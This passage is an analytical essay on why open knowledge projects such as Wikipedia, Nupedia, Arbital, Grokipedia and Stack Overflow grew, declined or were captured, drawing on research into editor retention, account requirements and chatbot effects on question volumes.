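This proposition has held up less well than the others. Geiger (2017), in *But it wouldn't be an encyclopedia; it would be a wiki*, found that early Wikipedians constantly modified the original wiki software. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, argued that hundreds of thousands of people could not have worked together without those changes. Nupedia spent its first months working by email while Sanger recruited writers, so it can hardly have failed because it paid too much attention to software. Hill's 2013 paper keeps only the other three propositions. These cases still seem to support a weaker version, that founders can start with crude tools and improve them once people are using them.

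Contributing to Wikipedia also took very little effort, which was Hill's third point. A visitor could fix a typo without logging in and never come back. At Nupedia the smallest useful contribution was much bigger, and the Distributed Encyclopedia expected each author to host a web page. Everything2 fits this explanation less well, since its problem seems to have been confusion more than effort. Sanger doubts that all of this openness was necessary. He thinks compulsory accounts would have slowed early growth but made little difference in the end.

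Hill's fourth proposition, the least intuitive, is that Wikipedia encouraged people to contribute by making authorship less prominent. The site records who made every edit, but readers have to look for that information. Hill argues that people felt freer to change text that seemed to belong to nobody, and felt less pressure to write something brilliant. On Everything2, by contrast, the author's name stood at the top of each piece, and other users rewarded authors with points.

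Stack Overflow, which is outside Hill's sample, is the obvious counterexample because it names authors and awards them points, yet it attracted an enormous crowd. The two cases are easier to reconcile if the right amount of credit depends on the product. One person can write a complete answer to a programming question and reasonably want recognition for it, but a good article on France needs hundreds of people to rewrite one another's sentences, and a byline makes that harder.

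Fernandez reports that Hill explains the exceptions by arguing that the factors work together. Wikipedia had a familiar goal, was easy to contribute to, and gave contributors little ownership of the text, while no other project had more than two of these three features.

### Small tasks, search traffic and luck

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who studied how volunteers write free software, offered a different account. Reagle draws on it to argue that large collaborations depend on work that people can divide into small pieces and do in any order. Project Gutenberg, which puts old books online, is a good test. At first a volunteer typically had to type in or correct a whole book. In 2000 a companion project called Distributed Proofreaders began handing out single pages, with two people checking each one, and by October 2004 it had finished 5,000 titles. The product was a familiar book throughout,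 so familiarity can't explain the change, though better scanners and more internet users surely helped.

Benkler's point about small tasks overlaps with Hill's about low effort, but only Benkler's explains one of Nupedia's problems. Nupedia divided its work into seven steps, but each step had to wait for the one before, so a single busy reviewer could hold up an article for months. On Wikipedia, one person can correct a date while another adds a missing paragraph.

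None of this explains why people wanted to help. Sanger credits the free licence, which assured contributors that their work would stay free for everyone to read. In an early interview, Heise's *The Online Library of Alexandria*, Wales spoke of the sense of doing something important. He also said that 1,200 to 1,400 people were making more than 100 edits a month, so Wikipedia had a core of very committed editors as well as people who occasionally fixed typos. But Nupedia offered the same mission and, from January 2001, a similar licence. High ideals may be necessary for an unpaid encyclopedia, but they don't explain why Wikipedia grew and Nupedia didn't.

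Timing partly explains which projects grew. In 1993 Interpedia's planners could not tell whether the web or one of its rivals would win, and search engines were still experimental. By 2001 the web had won and search engines were established, and Wikipedia benefited from what Sanger called the Google effect. Each time Google indexed more of Wikipedia's pages, more readers arrived, and some of them wrote new pages for Google to index. Mentions on Slashdot, a popular technology news site, also brought waves of readers.

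But Everything2 could have benefited from the same loop of search traffic and growth, since it had opened about three years earlier and already had money and attention from Slashdot. Search traffic can multiply a project's growth only if arriving readers can see what to do and do it at once. Traffic therefore complements Hill's explanation. It could also turn a modest early lead, such as 2,000 people on a mailing list, into a huge one.

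Reagle gives considerable weight to luck, and the taco-stand dinner is hard to leave out of the story. Fernandez objects that nobody can measure luck, so crediting it amounts to calling Wikipedia's success inexplicable. He is too strict in one respect. When growth feeds on itself, small accidents can lead to large differences, and someone could measure how much outcomes vary by launching many identical projects, though nobody has done that with encyclopedias. Fernandez makes a better, more practical point that editors who don't know why their project worked tend to respond to every new problem by adding volunteers.

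### What one success can show

With one success and seven failures, it is easy to find a pattern. If three of Wikipedia's features had no effect on success, and each of the other seven projects had a 50% chance of having each feature, any one of those projects would have all three with probability 1/8. The chance that only Wikipedia had all three would then be (7/8)⁷, or about 39%, and higher still if a researcher could choose the features after studying the cases. Hill was open about this. He called his findings propositions, and in 2011 he hoped to test them on a larger data set. His interviews carry a further risk, because founders were explaining their failures to him years after Wikipedia had become famous.

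The failures support firmer conclusions, mostly negative ones. Expert backing was not enough for Nupedia, nor was the BBC's support for h2g2 or early publicity for Everything2. Wikipedia's growth proved that an encyclopedia can become huge without anyone approving articles before publication, but not that a copy of Wikipedia would grow too, especially once Wikipedia already existed.

### Experts, bylines and parallel versions

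Sanger had come to believe that difficult people drove good contributors away from Wikipedia, and he remembered two historians with doctorates whom silly disputes had worn down. His next attempt, Citizendium, which opened to the public in March 2007, therefore required real names, moderated behaviour strictly and gave experts what it called gentle oversight. A reader who spotted a typo had to request an account before fixing it. The site still exists, but a report on its fifth anniversary, which *'Wikipedia' directory* lists, already called it "dead in the water". Hill's theory and Wikipedia's six-year lead both predict this outcome, so we can't tell from Citizendium which explanation is right.

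On Knol, which Google opened in 2008, authors signed their articles, decided who could edit them, and could take a share of the advertising revenue. Several people could write competing articles on the same subject. Neither Google's dominance in search nor the payments to contributors kept the site going, and Google closed it in 2012.

Some encyclopedias with expert authors and bylines have lasted, though they have stayed small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has published peer-reviewed articles since 1995 and has around 900. Scholarpedia, which concentrates on science and medicine, had 1,816 by December 2022. Both generally invite or approve their authors and credit them by name, which academics value. A philosopher looking for a reliable article may not mind that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has so few.

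The idea behind Knol's competing articles, letting each side write its own version, was older than Knol. One of Wales's partners wanted this for Nupedia in 2000, but Sanger and Wales turned it down. Sanger has since changed his mind, and *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* (DiResta, 2025) reports that he now wants Wikipedia to allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Proposal*, thinks such wikis are almost always abandoned. He argues that the parallel versions get so few edits that their authors leave, and then everyone else does too. If 1,000 edits a month are spread evenly over 100 articles, each article gets ten. With four versions of every article, each version gets two and a half. Anyone who learns that Latchkey's version 4 encrypts its passwords must also correct all four articles or leave three wrong.

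Gwern says he can't think of a single clear success, though he is generalising from the wikis he knows, without a systematic count. In his experience, successful wikis keep one agreed version, maintained mostly by a small group of devoted editors. He would still allow personal entries below a shared one. In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, adds that wikis do best when their subject comes with a clear structure. Video games are an example, since their developers have already divided them into levels and enemies. This is close to Hill's point about familiar products, and it comes from quite different cases.

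### Arbital

Arbital was a much more ambitious project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, proposed it in 2014 as a site for explaining and debating difficult ideas. Alexei Andreev, one of its founders, recalls in his unusually frank *Arbital postmortem* that he looked into earlier projects of the kind, found a "huge graveyard", and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015 and began to write the software.

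The plan, which Yudkowsky described in 55 pages, had five parts: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings for content, and ratings for users. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users. Yudkowsky thought that users couldn't give useful feedback on a product they hadn't seen working, and that he could judge for himself when the design was right. A private test version for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety group where Yudkowsky worked, was ready at the end of 2015, but his colleagues there didn't start using it until many months later, and then only slowly. Meanwhile, the team was building features for one serious user, including a question-and-answer system that got almost no questions.

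In 2016 two more people joined, and Arbital concentrated on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Everyone they asked liked the idea, but Andreev eventually realised that people wanted to read such explanations and almost nobody wanted to write them. The team built an elaborate system to choose a sequence of pages to suit what each reader already knew, then spent months adjusting it around a set of about 30 pages. Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, was popular, but the team couldn't tell whether readers liked the software or just the writing. At its height the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day. A switch to debates went no better, and in early 2017 Andreev burned out.

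Much of this seems to illustrate Hill's discarded proposition about content and technology. It also fits the one about familiarity, since for a long time the founders had no short explanation of what Arbital was. Andreev mainly regrets not looking for users much earlier, for example by moving an existing forum or popular bloggers onto the site.

In the discussion under *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev's 2017 announcement that the original plan had failed, several readers offered a simpler explanation, that the site had never properly opened. One said that nobody had promoted the platform and that people could join only by invitation, and wondered how its founders could blame a shortage of writers. Another had tried to make an account and failed. When Andreev posted the announcement, visitors could still only propose comments for approval, because the team had worried about trolls, "somewhat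 prematurely" as he admitted.

Andreev answered that the team had approached many people about the mathematics, and that for the debates it had invited people who already blogged a lot and were excited about the site. If they didn't write much, less enthusiastic strangers would presumably have written even less. This is reasonable if founders can tell in advance who will contribute. Wikipedia's history suggests that they often can't, and that a stranger who would never agree to write an article may still fix a sentence. Arbital gave such people little chance to contribute. Its failure is therefore good evidence that experts rarely write long explanations for free, but it tells us little about what an open version would have attracted. Andreev agreed that the team had probably made a mistake about openness, but thought the bigger problem was that it never settled what users should do once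 they arrived.

### Grokipedia

If too few people will write articles, a company can now have a language model write them. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia with more than 850,000 articles, all written by its language model, Grok. Wikipedia took years to reach that number. A month later DiResta, who researches online manipulation, wrote that the site had no human editors or talk pages, and that readers who found a mistake could only send a suggestion to the chatbot.

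Grokipedia still depends on a crowd, so it is a poor test of whether an encyclopedia can do without one, even though it appears to remove every obstacle that stopped Nupedia and Arbital. Alexios Mantzarlis, who analysed the site with Hal Triedman at Cornell Tech, found that most of it copied Wikipedia or paraphrased it lightly. Wikipedia's volunteers had already chosen the topics, found the sources and argued over the wording. Grok's text differed from Wikipedia's mainly on controversial subjects.

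About 85% of Grokipedia's controversial articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. For sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted, the figures were nearly 22% and 2%. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times.

Grokipedia's defenders would say that counting its citations to sources Wikipedia lists as unreliable assumes those lists are fair. Musk created the site to "purge out the propaganda" he sees in Wikipedia, and Sanger, now one of Wikipedia's sharpest critics, argues that the lists reflect its editors' politics. If Sanger is right, the counts measure disagreement with Wikipedia more than accuracy. The defenders have a point about the method, because an article can cite a bad source for a true statement or to document what the source published, so the counts can't establish an error rate.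 But it is harder to see how citing Stormfront makes an encyclopedia more neutral. Replacing Wikipedia's editors also doesn't remove the danger of capture, since one company now controls every Grokipedia article, including Musk's own entry, which DiResta considers hagiographic.

The best evidence her account gives about errors is a single case, and she is an interested party because it concerns her own entry. Grokipedia stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 American election, which she says is a fabrication. She reported this and other mistakes to the chatbot, and it corrected them about two weeks later. That isn't very slow, and mistakes on Wikipedia can last longer. But she knew the claim was false because it was about her. The entry had no talk page, so people who read it during those two weeks could not see that anyone disputed it.

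## Long-run records: how Wikipedia's rules protect it and how they fail

Wikipedia keeps almost every edit and comment, along with its date and the account that made it. Researchers can therefore study how a rule affected articles and their editors, even years later. Two of the best-known studies of these records cover many of the same years and seem to disagree. One concludes that stricter rules made articles more reliable, and the other that they drove newcomers away.

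### How the sceptics won

In Wikipedia's early years, the article on homeopathy presented the views of advocates and then those of critics. By 2020, its first line described homeopathy as a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine. The neutrality policy was still in force, but Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, argues that editors had gradually reinterpreted it, and that they could do so because many who disagreed had left.

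Steinsson, a political scientist, examined the opening sections of 63 Wikipedia articles on subjects that attract pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He rated a stable version from the end of each year on a five-step scale. At one end, the article treats the fringe view as normal and leaves out criticism. In the middle is "false balance", where mainstream experts get more emphasis but the other side still has room to rebut them. At the far end, the article rejects the fringe view in Wikipedia's own voice. Between 2001 and 2020, none of the 63 articles moved towards the fringe end, and articles created later tended to start out more sceptical.

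The change began because the neutrality policy was ambiguous, and editors disagreed about what it required when nearly all scientists were on one side. One camp, which Steinsson calls Anti-Fringe, wanted strong sources and plain statements of fact. The Pro-Fringe camp wanted a wider range of sources, with each claim presented as somebody's opinion. The arbitration committee stepped in on the most chaotic pages. Its rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mainly punished prolific Pro-Fringe editors, officially for their behaviour. Between 2005 and 2008, a fairly small group of experienced editors, many of them from the Anti-Fringe camp, also wrote new guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical claims.

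Each victory made the next one easier. Experienced editors knew the rules better and had a better chance of becoming administrators. Having more allies also helped, because Wikipedia limits how often one person may undo other people's changes. Four allies can share the work of reverting an opponent, who may exceed the limit by responding alone. Some pro-fringe editors exceeded it and were banned, while others left or adapted to the new reading of the policy. By 2017, many of the people who had blocked earlier attempts to ban sources were gone, and editors voted to stop citing the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, for statements of fact. Over the next four years, they added 38 more sources to the list of those not to be cited this way.

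To check that the departures went beyond these 63 articles, Steinsson sampled hotly contested votes on fringe topics and looked up what later happened to the voters. Pro-fringe voters disappeared at a higher rate. He also considers whether Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum in 2016 changed editors' minds, but the articles had started to shift long before. An influx of newcomers with different views also seems unlikely to explain the shift, since newcomers had little influence over the rules. These are good reasons to prefer his explanation, but they don't prove it. Nobody can observe an English Wikipedia whose pro-fringe editors stayed, so the evidence is a correlation between their departure and the better articles, supported by a detailed account of the order of events.

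The scale also measures which side an article takes, which is a good guide to accuracy only where the evidence clearly favours one side. It works well for homeopathy and climate change, and less well for politics. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) notes that the study counts liberal editors as anti-fringe and conservative ones as pro-fringe, with little justification. Steinsson published his ratings of the articles but not how he classified each editor, so other researchers can't easily check the editor departures on which his explanation depends.

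Losing one side of an argument could also make articles worse. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020), a review of Wikipedia research, describes a study in which articles on contentious topics tended to become better when their editors were more politically polarised. The theory of correlated errors would predict this, since opponents notice different mistakes. The two findings are compatible if the useful opponents are those who accept the same standards of evidence. A conservative and a liberal who both rely on economic statistics can correct each other, but someone who rejects clinical trials will mostly prolong the dispute over homeopathy.

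But the process Steinsson describes can remove either kind of opponent. In June 2026, editors indefinitely banned Sanger, who had long objected to how they interpreted the neutrality policy he wrote. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, they concluded that he had urged his followers elsewhere to influence the site's content and had ignored an earlier warning. Sanger says the ban proves that Wikipedia suppresses ideological diversity. Both sides could be partly right, because enforcing a reasonable conduct rule can still remove a critic of the content rules.

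### Why newcomers stopped staying

The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, blame the way the community had protected itself during its rapid growth. Editors had reasons to be strict. Vandals were numerous, one biography had caused a libel scandal, and in 2006 Wales had urged them to care more about quality than quantity.

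To test whether more edits were being rejected because newcomers were getting worse, Halfaker and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers judged each newcomer's first editing session without seeing its date. They separated vandals and jokers from people who were at least trying to help, such as someone who adds a true but one-sided paragraph. The share trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady, so newcomers were no longer getting much worse by the time the decline began.

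Their treatment did get worse. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of these well-meaning newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session. A year later the figure was 18.2%. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover.

First-session reverts can explain only part of this fall. If every well-meaning newcomer who was reverted in their first session in 2007 had left for good, and everyone else had stayed at the 2006 rate, the survival rate would have been 81.8% of 25.6%, or about 21%, still far above 11.7%. Deleted articles, later reverts and curt warnings may account for some of the difference, and so may changes outside Wikipedia, such as the growth of Facebook.

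Halfaker and colleagues also compared individual newcomers, controlling for when they joined and how much they edited at first. Among well-meaning newcomers, a revert was associated with 39% lower odds of staying, and a deletion with 55% lower odds. A revert by a bot or by someone using patrol software was associated with a further 88% reduction in those odds, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 99%. These are correlations too, and newcomers who understand the site poorly may be more likely both to be reverted and to lose interest.

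There is more direct evidence that the software made rejection less personal. In 2010, when newcomers went to an article's talk page to discuss a revert, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time. Users of Huggle, a program for judging and undoing edits quickly, replied only 7% of the time. The rules had also become harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and in 2011 people made only 16 proposals.

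Newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying, but this may be because editors prefer to write to people who already look committed. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) avoided this problem with a large controlled experiment, which tested a homepage for new editors on 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), which summarises the results for 244,060 newcomers, the homepage and its suggested tasks made people slightly more likely to make a first edit but did not keep them on the site for longer. An earlier feature that let newcomers report how their editing was going and get replies from experienced editors increased retention slightly. A welcoming page does not seem to make up for whatever happens after the first edit.

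Counts of Wikipedia's editors can mislead because they define "active" differently. Steinsson's figure of nearly 140,000 active editors in May 2021 does not show a recovery from 56,400, because it comes from Wikipedia's own page on its editors, which counts anyone who has made even one edit in the previous 30 days. By the older standard of five edits a month, English Wikipedia had fallen to about 30,000 editors by early 2014 and then roughly levelled off. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* still describes the editor population as declining since 2007, but the studies it cites for this date from 2009 and 2013. Wikipedia has survived its decline so far, although chatbots may now be taking away some of the readers who would have become editors.

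### The same curve on smaller wikis

One explanation for the decline is that Wikipedia was nearly finished and needed fewer people. Halfaker and colleagues doubted this because editors had rated only 0.362% of its articles as good. But evidence from Wikipedia alone can't rule out this explanation or the rise of Facebook, because the possible causes overlapped in time.

TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) therefore repeated much of the analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, a company Wales co-founded that is now called Fandom. Most of its wikis cover video games, television series and other hobbies. The sample was the top 1% of wikis by number of registered editors, which was 740 wikis according to later research and 769 according to the researchers' own summary, Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018). On average, the number of active editors grew for three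 or four years and then fell. Newcomers became less likely to stay as a wiki aged, and those whose edits were rejected were less likely to stay than other newcomers. Policy pages also became harder to change, especially for newcomers.

The wikis had started in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of a wiki's age from that of the calendar date. This makes it unlikely that some event in 2007 explains the whole pattern. However, the sample contains only wikis that had attracted many editors, which limits how far the finding generalizes. Nearly all projects chosen because they became popular will show a rise, and some of the later decline may just reflect fading interest in a game or series.

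TeBlunthuis and colleagues also left out some of the original tests. They did not judge whether newcomers meant well, partly because they couldn't read many of the languages, and reverts with patrol software were too rare on Wikia to study in the same way. The link between rejection and leaving is still a correlation in their data, but it now spans hundreds of communities, so a peculiarity of Wikipedia is a poor explanation. Hill's group has since found a similar curve in the amount of new content. The University of Washington reports that new content on successful sites typically rises steeply, then begins a gradual decline after five to seven years.

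### Requiring an account

Account requirements, a much smaller barrier, provide better evidence about cause and effect. On most Wikia wikis, as on Wikipedia, visitors could edit without an account. Some wikis' administrators asked Wikia to turn this off, and the change took effect suddenly, apparently without announcement. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) used 136 of these changes as natural experiments. They compared each wiki in the eight weeks before the change with the same wiki in the eight weeks after, adjusting for its existing trend.

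| Weekly measure on a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.64 | 8.12 | +22% |
| Edits that others later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting words (each word counted once for every later version it survives, up to seven) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The requirement was very effective against bad edits, but for every bad edit it prevented, the wiki lost about six that nobody would have reverted. This ratio slightly overstates the loss, because some of the lost edits were reverts, which the wiki needed less often with less vandalism. Even if each of the 34 bad edits prevented per week had needed its own revert, the wiki would still have lost about 174 other edits a week, or about five for every bad one.

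People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the new rule only required them to log in. The number of their unreverted edits fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw think that strangers' edits, even clumsy ones, prompt regular contributors to improve a page. For example, if someone adds a badly written sentence about a new character to a television series wiki, a regular may fix it and then write the rest of the paragraph.

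The wikis chose when to make the switch, which could have biased the results. Administrators may have acted during a wave of vandalism that would have ended anyway, in which case the 77% is too high. That would less easily explain why good edits dropped in the same week. Results also varied widely between wikis. Good edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50, and the number of new editors fell on more wikis than it rose on, even though the average was higher. Eight weeks is too short to test Sanger's belief that compulsory accounts would have made little difference to Wikipedia in the end.

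A project with plenty of contributors and too few reviewers might still accept this trade. Reverting 44 bad edits a week would exhaust three volunteers, though a community of hundreds could do it easily. Losing good edits hurts a young project most, because it is still trying to attract contributors, but such a project is also likely to have very few people to clean up after vandals.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

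Rules that let experienced editors drive out opponents do not guarantee that the right side wins. Steinsson notes that Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules as the English edition but lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-gay rhetoric.

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and slanted it towards the far right. Articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The article on Jasenovac, where the regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, presented it as a labour camp. When other editors objected, administrators reverted their changes and blocked their accounts. Croatian newspapers reported on the bias in 2013, and the education minister told pupils not to use the site, but the group kept control for about seven more years.

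Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why the same thing had not happened to Serbian Wikipedia. It was a good comparison because the two editions were similar in size and age, their languages are very close, and both faced nationalists who wanted to rewrite the history of the same wars. The researchers interviewed members of both communities and people with responsibilities across all the Wikipedias. They also considered the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions.

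They identified three conditions that came together only in the Croatian case. Croatian Wikipedia was a valuable target, since an encyclopedia in the national language seems to speak for the nation. Its early administrators were slow to share their powers with newcomers. And it relied on personal ties and informal understandings, while the Serbian edition relied more on written procedures. Serbian Wikipedia was just as tempting a target, but it opened its administrator posts to more people early on, so no small circle could easily take them all. The Serbo-Croatian edition was less tempting because no nation regards it as its own.

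This explanation rests on one encyclopedia that was captured, a few neighbouring ones that were not, and interviews with people who already knew the outcome. With so few cases, other differences between the communities could have mattered as much. But part of the explanation fits other evidence. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* examined 683 large Wikia wikis to find out whether administrators tighten their hold as a community grows, and Hill and Shaw report in their review that several studies, including their own, have found early leaders becoming entrenched. Most entrenched leaders presumably just want to run a good wiki, but they are still a weakness because anyone who wins them over or replaces them gains control of the whole site.

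A small edition is easier for a group to take over than a large one. According to Steinsson, a candidate for administrator on English Wikipedia generally needs the support of 75% of voters. If a small edition applied the same threshold and 20 people voted, six of them could keep out any candidate. With 400 voters, it would take 101. English Wikipedia also has about 1,000 administrators, and noticeboards where people with no stake in an article can join a dispute. On Croatian Wikipedia, an editor whom the administrators had blocked could appeal only to the same administrators or to outsiders, most of whom couldn't read the articles. Many of those who gave up could write for the English or Serbo-Croatian editions instead, which left even fewer opponents on the Croatian one.

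Outsiders eventually ended it. In November 2020, after a long public discussion, volunteers from across the Wikimedia projects, the family of sites that includes all the Wikipedias, banned the group's most prominent administrator from all of them. Others in the group lost their posts, and the remaining editors began to repair the articles. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment confirming that the group had misused its powers to promote a nationalist version of history.

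The Foundation runs the servers, so it could have removed the administrators years earlier. It had some reason to hesitate, because the editions govern themselves. To overrule Croatian editors about Croatian history, the San Francisco charity would have had to rely on translations and on explanations from one side of the dispute. Worse leaders at the Foundation could also use the same power to take control of every edition at once. But leaving the matter to the community meant that only editors the administrators had not yet blocked could deal with it.

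## Natural experiments: Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after chatbots began to answer

Researchers have used two events as natural experiments to find out what happens to a crowd project when people can get their answers elsewhere. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in May 2024 Google began to show AI-written summaries above its search results throughout the United States. Both changes reached some sites and readers sooner than others. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia chose neither date, whereas the administrators of Wikia's wikis chose when to require accounts, which makes the effect of that requirement harder to determine.

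### Counting the questions

These monthly counts of new questions on Stack Overflow come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which drew on the site's public database in late October 2026.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
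| September 2026 | 969 |

Press reports disagree about the number of Stack Overflow questions in December 2025. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gives 3,607, and Oh's *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* gives 6,866. The figures differ mainly because of deletions. The public database has one table of posts still on the site and another that also includes deleted posts. According to the caption of Oh's chart, quoted by jpluimers (2026) in a blog post with the same title as Oh's article, the chart includes deleted questions. So 6,866 is roughly how many questions people asked, and the lower figures are probably how many remained when somebody counted. If Techzine's and Oh's figures both date from early January, 44% of December's questions had disappeared within weeks.

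The number of surviving questions from a given month also falls over time as more are deleted. hopeseekr, in *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*, found 25,566 questions for December 2024 just after that month ended. By August 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, only 17,938 were left. Techzine reported a 78% fall between the two Decembers, but it seems to have compared a count taken soon after the month ended with one that deletions had already reduced. Comparing counts taken just after each December gives a fall of 85%.

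The count for a given month can also rise over time. PPC Land found 3,314 questions for December 2025 and 1,076 for June 2026, both well below KIberblick's later figures. Deletion can't explain the increases, although restoring deleted questions could. Small monthly changes in these data mean little. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) wrongly put the monthly volume at about 300 on 5 January, probably by counting only the first few days of the new month.

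### Before and after November 2022

The decline began long before ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, annual totals stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor, dates the sustained fall from March 2018. The pandemic interrupted it in 2020, when programmers at home could no longer ask a colleague at the next desk.

In KIberblick's figures, monthly questions on Stack Overflow fell by 47% between March 2014 and November 2022, or about 7% a year. Over the next 46 months they fell by 99%, or about 71% a year. Had they kept falling by 7% a year, people would have asked about 82,000 questions in September 2026 instead of 969. The decline had already sped up to about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, but even at that rate, people would have asked about 58,000.

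Such projections are crude, because a community can lose members faster as it shrinks. Asking becomes less worthwhile when fewer people answer. But something must have sped up the decline so suddenly, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

### Four sites for comparison

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, chose four sites that resembled Stack Overflow but whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, take university-level and research-level questions, which the early free version of ChatGPT answered badly.

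On Stack Overflow, weekly posts, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, and the comparison sites help to estimate how much. If they lost 11% of their posts over the same months, Stack Overflow would have had about 53,400 posts a week without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's effect would then be the drop from 53,400 to 40,000, or about 25%.

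The calculation used weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023 and adjusted for each site's usual size and for events that affected all the sites in a given week. The estimated loss averaged 15% over the six months and grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the estimated loss averaged 10%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect by the usual statistical standard.

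This estimate assumes that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have followed the same path as the other four sites. It had done so for most of 2022, and the result held when the researchers allowed for each site's earlier trend or left out the Russian and Chinese sites. Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location. If ChatGPT drew people away from the comparison sites too, its true effect was larger than estimated, which is why del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound. A downturn at Western software companies in those months would make the estimate too high, because it would reduce activity on Stack Overflow much more than on a site for mathematicians.

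A downturn is a less likely explanation because posts tended to fall most for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, where ChatGPT had the most code to learn from. Neither a downturn nor a general dislike of Stack Overflow would obviously produce that pattern.

The researchers could not extend the comparison beyond May 2023, because good models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics. Their estimate therefore covers only the first six months of a decline that has since reached 99%.

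### Which questions went first

Chatbots may have taken over only the routine questions and left the interesting ones to people. Simin Li and Neha Sharma found some support for this in a working paper summarised by Knowledge at Wharton. They analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted a question as novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, about 1,700 a month. By the seventh month, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

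Tags are a rough guide to difficulty, because a beginner can pair two tags that nobody has paired before and a very hard question may carry only the Python tag. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found much less sign of sorting. The balance of upvotes and downvotes hardly changed, and people with one to ten earlier posts and people with 11 to 100 both cut back by a little over 20%.

Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, said in December 2025 that nearly all the questions the site lost in early 2023 were very simple and that people still brought the complex ones there. His account fits Li and Sharma's results for 2023 but not what happened later. Hopeseekr's data show 63,752 questions in June 2023. Taking 40.9% of these as novel gives about 26,000 novel questions. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were novel, the number of novel questions would still have fallen by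 96%.

Experts have been leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The decline in questions may have contributed as much as AI itself, since experts who want to help people or earn points need questions to answer.

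### Were the moderators to blame?

Many former users blame Stack Overflow itself for driving people away. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, questions began to decline in 2014, when the site became much more efficient at closing them. In April 2018, a company vice-president wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist. A 2023 study of 968 posts, described by PPC Land, found that 49% had problems such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Even hopeseekr, a top 1% contributor, stopped using the site after asking one question in 2024 and seeing it closed almost immediately.

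Overload explains some of this strictness. Bill Karwin, who has used Stack Overflow since 2008, estimates in a comment under hopeseekr's figures that at the peak there were 100 to 200 new questions a day for every person who regularly answered. He might answer ten on an active day. Many questions left out essential details, and some askers eventually admitted that they had posted the wrong code. As on Wikipedia, experienced users became less patient with newcomers because there were too few people to review what was posted.

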